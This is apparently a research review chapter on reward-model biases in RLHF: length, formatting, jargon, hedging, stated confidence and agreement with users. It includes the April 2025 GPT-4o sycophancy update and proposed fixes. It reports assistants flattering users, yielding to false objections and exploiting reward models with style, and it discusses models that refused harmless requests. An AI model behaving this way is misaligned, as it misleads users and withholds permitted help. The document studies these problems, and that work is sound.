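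The AlpacaEval win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, while mathematics accuracy rose by less than four points. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length but not formatting, so some of the apparent improvement may come from bold text.

A model may learn to use bold text often even without the deliberately biased pairs. Zhang and colleagues compare their models with one from RLHFlow, an open training project that ran iterative DPO from the same starting point. RLHFlow trained its reward model on more preference data, without the injected pairs, and the resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

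### Changing one feature at a time

Matched pairs show what a preference model rewards, but not whether readers would agree with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the same kinds of pairs. The researchers tested length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

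The researchers made their pairs with a method from *RATE* (2024). GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature. For length, it was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But a rewrite can also alter tone or tidy up wording, and comparing it with the original answer would count those changes as part of the feature's effect. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Side effects of rewriting should appear in both and largely cancel.

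The pairs don't isolate each feature perfectly. In one printed example, the vague answer is a long bulleted list and the specific answer is prose, so a preference model could have chosen the vague answer for its bullets. In another, the lengthened answer also adds new details about jogging and cortisol. The paper prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This may be a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs were less controlled than intended.

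The tests used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness, for which the questions were about language technology. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs.

The study measures skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a preference model, or the human majority, chooses the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. Equal skews don't guarantee low miscalibration, because the model and the human majority could each choose the exaggerated version half the time but in different pairs.

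| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Substantial |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Below the human rate | About 50% | 40.6% |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on over 50%. Given how often the models and the annotators each chose the technical version, unrelated choices would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the jargon scores contained no useful information about what readers preferred. Both measures are useful because the models chose the technical version less than half the time, which could look neutral without the disagreement rate.

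The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They differed most from people on length and vagueness, and chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how well the difference in a feature between two answers predicted which one was chosen. On average, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People were close to indifferent about length (−0.09), while length predicted the reward model's choices fairly well (+0.67).

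### Real and exaggerated preferences

Readers may like lists or want technical wording, in which case a reward model is right to reward them. The evidence from Bharadwaj and colleagues supports this for structure. People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers was structured, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

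In the same sample, labelers chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where the content stayed roughly the same, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with expertise, which readers want. The reward models had apparently learned to give higher scores for the terms themselves.

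Zhang and colleagues can't make this distinction because they have no human judgments of their matched pairs. They argue that formatting preferences cause trouble even if people share them, because a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. That is a reason to limit how far training can push a preference, but not to remove it from the reward model.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that statistically adjusting for a surface feature also removes any real quality that varies with it. Controlled rewriting avoids this problem to the extent that the rewrites preserve quality.

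However, the human verdicts aren't a firm standard for every feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Their 71.9% for length means the annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority, which is below the 25% expected if three people chose by coin toss. For vagueness, they were unanimous on 57%. Some of the disagreement between the reward models and the majority on length therefore reflects disagreement among the annotators.

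*BiasReducer* (2026) selected pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These votes can be used to test reward models, because a model that relies on style will get the pairs wrong. They show that some voters prefer plainer answers, but not how common such votes are, since the pairs were selected for that preference.

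### Counterfactual data augmentation

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs of answers in which neither showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the preferred answer unchanged and still labelled it as better. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases adding examples from Chatbot Arena.

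| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but nearly all of that improvement came from jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but their choices did not match people's much more often than before.

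The increases for structure and sycophancy are small enough to be chance, but the method makes overcorrection likely. The feature is always in the rejected response of a new pair, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the feature wherever it occurs. That helps if the original preference was exaggerated. But the reward models had favored structure about as much as people did, so training against it moved them away from the human rate.

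Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three preferences. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. The study did not train a policy against the corrected reward models, so it doesn't show how much the policy's style would have changed.

*DynaCF* (2026) instead rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize formatting, verbosity or tone. It then measures how much that answer's lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the rejected answer now scores higher. If it does, the reward model had depended on style to rank the pair correctly.

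### Later tests of LLM judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. The bias score, the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

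The same judges disagreed about length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama and the two Gemini models leaned toward the longer one, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter answer at −0.12. A judge's preference for formatting therefore doesn't predict its preference for length.

Soumik also had two people annotate 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. He concludes that the judges' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. Two annotators are too few to settle that, especially since annotators in the 2025 study chose structured answers about nine times in ten, though the two studies used different material and instructions. Votes in a French arena suggest a modest preference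 for formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) associates one standard deviation more bold text with 19% higher odds of winning.

Requiring a judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict lowered the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

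## Hedging and length: which way current reward models lean

Since the 2023 study of three RLHF tasks, developers have tried to train reward models that do not favor long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models to see which biases remain. The oldest is a 2023 model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), are built on Llama or Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At the time, Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 benchmark with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 26.4% for the DeBERTa-based model.

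### Concise and padded solutions

Math problems suit a test of length bias because a solution can get longer without its answer changing. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution much more verbosely while keeping the answer, which raised the average to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one as often after the rewrite as before.

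| Reward model | Chooses the correct answer when it is concise | Chooses the correct answer when it is verbose | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length rather than mathematical skill. The newer models could, but they scored the incorrect solution higher more often when the correct one was padded. Padding reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy to near chance.

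Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to discourage verbosity. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model with and without the curation. Some of the verbose solutions may also have deserved lower scores, since a small model wrote them and a longer explanation has more room for mistakes. It is reasonable to score a padded correct solution below a concise correct one, but hardly below a wrong one.

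Current reward models seem close to neutral about ordinary differences in length, but seem to score an answer lower when someone has deliberately padded it. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores had correlations with length of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa, but those figures mix answers to different prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlations were between −0.06 and +0.13 for the newer models and +0.17 for DeBERTa. The reward models in the 2023 study had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 within a prompt, though on other tasks.

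### A penalty for admitting doubt

All five models leaned the same way on hedging. Fein and colleagues presented answers either directly, as "The answer is" followed by the answer, or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four combinations as

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

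A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful but warns the reader about a wrong one. This ranking was tested on four sets of questions covering mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beats a direct wrong answer (range over four sets) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 |
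| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. DeBERTa's fell the least, but it also started lowest. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The only exception to the preference for direct wrong answers was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it chose the hedged correct answer 62.6% of the time.

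The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model got the question right. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer higher than the hedged version 99.7% of the time on academic questions it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. These tests used one rather conspicuous phrase at the start of a short answer, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a "probably" in the middle of a paragraph.

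Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in the same DeBERTa model in an earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked for the capitals of countries and had the model score only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", without the capital. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Unfinished sentences are an unusual thing to score, but the model doesn't seem to simply favor emphatic language, because adding "I'm certain" also lowered the score.

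Zhou and colleagues traced the penalty to the preference data behind that reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. As with length, a small imbalance in the labels accompanied a large difference in the scores. They interpret the imbalance as annotator bias, but they did not hold the content fixed. Writers often hedge when they don't know the answer, so the hedged texts may have been worse for other reasons. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated its overall quality. People also noticed fewer errors in assertive answers.

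### Stated confidence scores

A model can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues added random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench. Reward models consistently scored an answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with a confidence of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. They also chose RewardBench's rejected answer much more often when it had the high number and the preferred answer had the low one.

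Two policies, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, showed a matching change. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, both stated a wide range of confidence levels before preference training and mostly high ones after it.

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to score a preferred answer higher when its stated confidence is high, and a rejected answer higher when its stated confidence is low. It requires no new labels, but it treats the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence, which isn't always true. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer as r̂, and then computes

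r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of earlier scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. A confidence of 0.9 raises an answer's score from 1.5 to 1.9, but lowers another answer's score from 0.5 to 0.1. The policy therefore gains by being confident only when its answer scores above average. A weakness is that r̄ comes from many prompts, so an answer could fall below the average just because its prompt tends to get low scores.

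Both remedies reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA directly, the error was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%, and scores on two tests of conversational ability changed little.

The evidence that ordinary PPO harms calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues report that calibration generally deteriorates, but in their Llama3-8B results, calibration error fell after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. The model had become more accurate in all nine, which narrows the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy even if that confidence also rises.

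### Does RLHF make models hedge too much?

A common complaint about RLHF is that it makes models too cautious. Lambert recalls people saying that several models released in 2023, most prominently the chat versions of Llama 2, had received "too much RLHF". Such models refused harmless requests just for containing words like "kill". He adds that these refusals have become less prominent. However, OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, acknowledges feedback that the previous model still sometimes refused safe questions or sounded "overly cautious or preachy". In both the announcement and the *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI says the new model uses fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". The company was apparently correcting too much caution and too much assertion in the same model.

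These complaints are compatible with reward models penalizing doubt, because people call several different habits "hedging". Calibrated uncertainty conveys how likely a claim is to be wrong. Defensive caveats, such as a warning before a harmless medical answer, guard against harm or blame, and a model may add them even to well-supported claims. Vague answers, which reward models favored in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, can avoid specific claims without expressing any doubt.

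The evidence suggests that RLHF reduces hedging meant to convey calibrated uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues prompted models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to indicate how certain they were. The base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. Across nine deployed models from 2023, 47% of the answers phrased with certainty were wrong.

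In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with an expression of certainty. When a reply began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. If training removes a hedge from an uncertain claim, readers are likely to take the claim as settled.

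More hedging would not help much unless it tracked the model's internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between that certainty and the assertiveness of the model's wording. Some of the wording comes from pretraining. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, the frequency of hedging phrases in pretraining data varies by subject, so a model may hedge on a topic because hedges are common in text about it.

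Defensive caveats probably come more from safety training. Lambert links the early refusals to the emphasis on safety in the first applications of RLHF. A reward model that favors harmless answers can reward a disclaimer while penalizing "I'm not sure". Fein and colleagues did not include disclaimers in their hedging tests.

Preference data can also teach a reward model to favor hedging. For one comparison in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs whose preferred answers were longer and contained more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Grading claims for accuracy also encourages hedging, because a vague or tentative claim is harder to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, counters this by allowing one hedge per 90 words and multiplying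 the reward by about 0.905 for each extra hedge. Five extra hedges would reduce the reward by 39%.

The complaint is therefore fair about refusals and caveats, but the evidence on factual answers mostly shows models expressing too little doubt. That evidence comes largely from models released in 2023 and from small reward models. No study here measured all three habits in the same model before and after RLHF.

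### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues tried to correct finished reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the last hidden state h. The researchers collected these states for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and for matched answers without it. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector p, called a probe, points in the direction in which hedged and direct answers differ on average. They then removed that component from every new hidden state:

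h_null = h − α(p·h)p.

When α = 1, this is a null-space projection, which removes the component along p and leaves the rest unchanged. The final layer then computes the score from h_null.

A penalty on hedging can change how answers rank. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a hedged answer and −1 for a direct one, the second measures correctness, and the score is the second minus the first. A direct correct answer at (−1, 2) scores 3. The same answer with a hedge, at (1, 2), scores 1, which is below the 1.5 for a direct wrong answer at (−1, 0.5). Setting the first number to zero gives both correct answers a score of 2 and the wrong one 0.5.

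The method worked in much this way for hedging, and for length in most of the models.

| Reward model | Chooses the verbose correct answer, before → after | Accuracy lost to hedging (points), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
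| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement on verbose solutions was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy returned to roughly chance, as expected if it had been choosing by length.

The models still had preferences between direct and hedged answers after the hedging direction was removed. On academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but only 33.7% when it had not. The hidden state evidently still contained some information about the reward model's confidence. The effect was less consistent in mathematics, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred direct answers even on questions it had got wrong.

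Removing the bias toward stated confidence had mixed results. Fein and colleagues offered each reward model three confidence labels, low, medium and high, and measured whether it chose higher ones for questions it answered correctly. Fully removing the confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where half-strength removal left it unchanged. The direction contained both a bias toward confidence and useful information about correctness.

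Position bias means a reward model's accuracy depends on where the correct answer appears in a list of options. The projection reduced this bias unevenly across models. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed near 7.7.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point after each of these corrections, but the statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of five points, about the spread among the benchmark's top five models. The length correction also removed the newer models' penalty on padding, which made their scores rise slightly more with length on RewardBench 2. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

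Correcting for length matters most when a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-N sampling and GRPO. Fein and colleagues tested their probe against a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the effect of length across all prompts together. On AlpacaEval, the Huang method cut the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within a single prompt was still 0.116. A new probe, built from the longest and shortest answers to other AlpacaEval prompts, lowered the within-prompt average to 0.035.

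The answers selected with the corrected scores were only slightly better. With 64 candidates per mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and DeBERTa accounted for all of the gain. On AlpacaEval, judges preferred the new selections for four reward models, by at most 54% to 46%, and the original selections for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected rewards. That would be a useful test because optimization can exploit any remaining biases.

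### Model-specific style and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues classify two biases as too complex for this remedy, one of which is a preference for the style of particular language models. To measure it, they calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models, then compared each model's figure with the median of the others. An answer that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Both Llama-based reward models favored Qwen's style over that of Llama 3.1, so a preference for a reward model's own family can't fully explain the pattern. The preference may not always be a bias, because answers typical of a stronger model may be better.

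They also trained classifiers to detect each bias in the hidden states, removed the direction each classifier found, and then trained new classifiers. They report AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style, and from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length. One direction therefore seems to account for most of what a simple classifier can detect in both cases, which makes the boundary between simple and complex biases less clear than the paper suggests.

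The evidence is stronger for sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model had answered correctly on its own and added "I think the answer is" followed by a suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of cases in which the reward models scored it above the correct answer ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. It was 31% for the benchmark leader, Skywork-Llama-8B.

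Removing the direction associated with agreement also removed useful agreement. On the reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, correct suggestions helped 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. In mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures. It followed wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct suggestions helped 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

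This may be because the hidden states represent agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one mainly as agreement. The classifiers struggled to distinguish the two, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77. A correction that reduces only the harmful kind would therefore have to account for whether the user is right.

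## Flattery: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when honest advice would have been better. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from two posts by the company.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

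OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second post, on May 2, gave a more complicated account.

### How the reward signals changed

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

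OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its "early assessment" was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal was based on user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, so it probably increased the sycophancy. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

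A weighted sum with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favor flattery even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI published no weights, scores or reward models, and did not describe the primary signal.

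### How the update passed review

The offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. But one of the measures in these tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved.

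Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The evaluations required before deployment didn't test for sycophancy either. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

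Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned to run an "alpha" test with volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. Its first post had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

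OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI's posts don't include a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so readers can't separate its effect from that of the other changes. Experiments on other models can show only that the proposed mechanism is possible.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already examined that mechanism in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in several ways. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants also gave more positive feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it.

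To test whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression then predicted which answer people had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

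They then optimized answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to match the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback. Optimizing against the same preference model can therefore raise or lower one kind of sycophancy, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the optimization method.

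A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Part of the 95% may reflect a preference for detail or good writing, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates for its high score under an earlier preference model. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the most difficult misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

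Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed three sets of human preferences with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data may correctly reward agreement in many conversations but also reward it when the user is mistaken.

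### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition under which this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and suppose that a share p of the reference model's answers agree with it. After optimization with a KL penalty of weight β, that share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

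For example, let p be 20%, let every agreeing answer score 0.1 higher than every correcting one, and let β be 0.1. The optimal policy then agrees 40% of the time. If only 1% of the reference model's answers had agreed, the share would rise to 2.7%. A model that already corrects almost every false claim therefore has some protection against a biased reward.

Weak optimization favors whichever group of answers has the higher average score, but under strong optimization a few unusually high scores can decide which group grows. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1, and the tenth scores 0.4. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, and under weak optimization (β = 1) their share falls from 20% to 19.4%. Under strong optimization (β = 0.1), it rises to 59%. A short or cautious training run could therefore reduce sycophancy while a longer one with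 the same reward model increased it.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if labelers chose agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, agreement would win 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds would be about −0.09.

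Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. ChatGPT's thumbs signal comes from the users who wrote the prompts, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers judged other people's misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would help explain why the new signal favored agreement, but they don't test it.

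The study does test how often current reward models have the bias. The researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts and favored the correcting answers on the rest.

Best-of-N sampling then increased sycophancy on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second. This result was nearly guaranteed, since selecting answers with a reward model that scores agreement higher tends to favor agreement. But it shows that a bias measured on answers one model was instructed to write carries over to the ordinary answers of another. The tested model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

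### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the value that just prevents agreement from becoming more common:

λ = β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

In the first example, λ is 0.1, equal to the advantage that agreeing answers had. In the example with a few very high scores, λ is about 0.18, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. Among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the reference model, the corrected reward produces the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. It leaves the relative probabilities of the correcting answers unchanged, so it preserves improvements in their clarity or detail.

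Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. Unlike the attempts to remove a single sycophancy direction from reward models, either version would avoid penalizing agreement with users who are right. But both require a detector that identifies, during training, whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees. Users often imply a claim without stating it, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not train a model with their correction. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

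The correction also takes the reference model's rate of agreement as the limit, and that rate may already be high.

### Sycophancy before preference training, and in current models

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at successive stages of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often a model choosing between two options picks the one that matches the user's stated opinion, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice for emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance and acceptance of the user's assumptions. Each cell in the table gives the scores after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in the final model.

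| Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6% | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7% | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9% | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5% | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7% | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5% | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0% |

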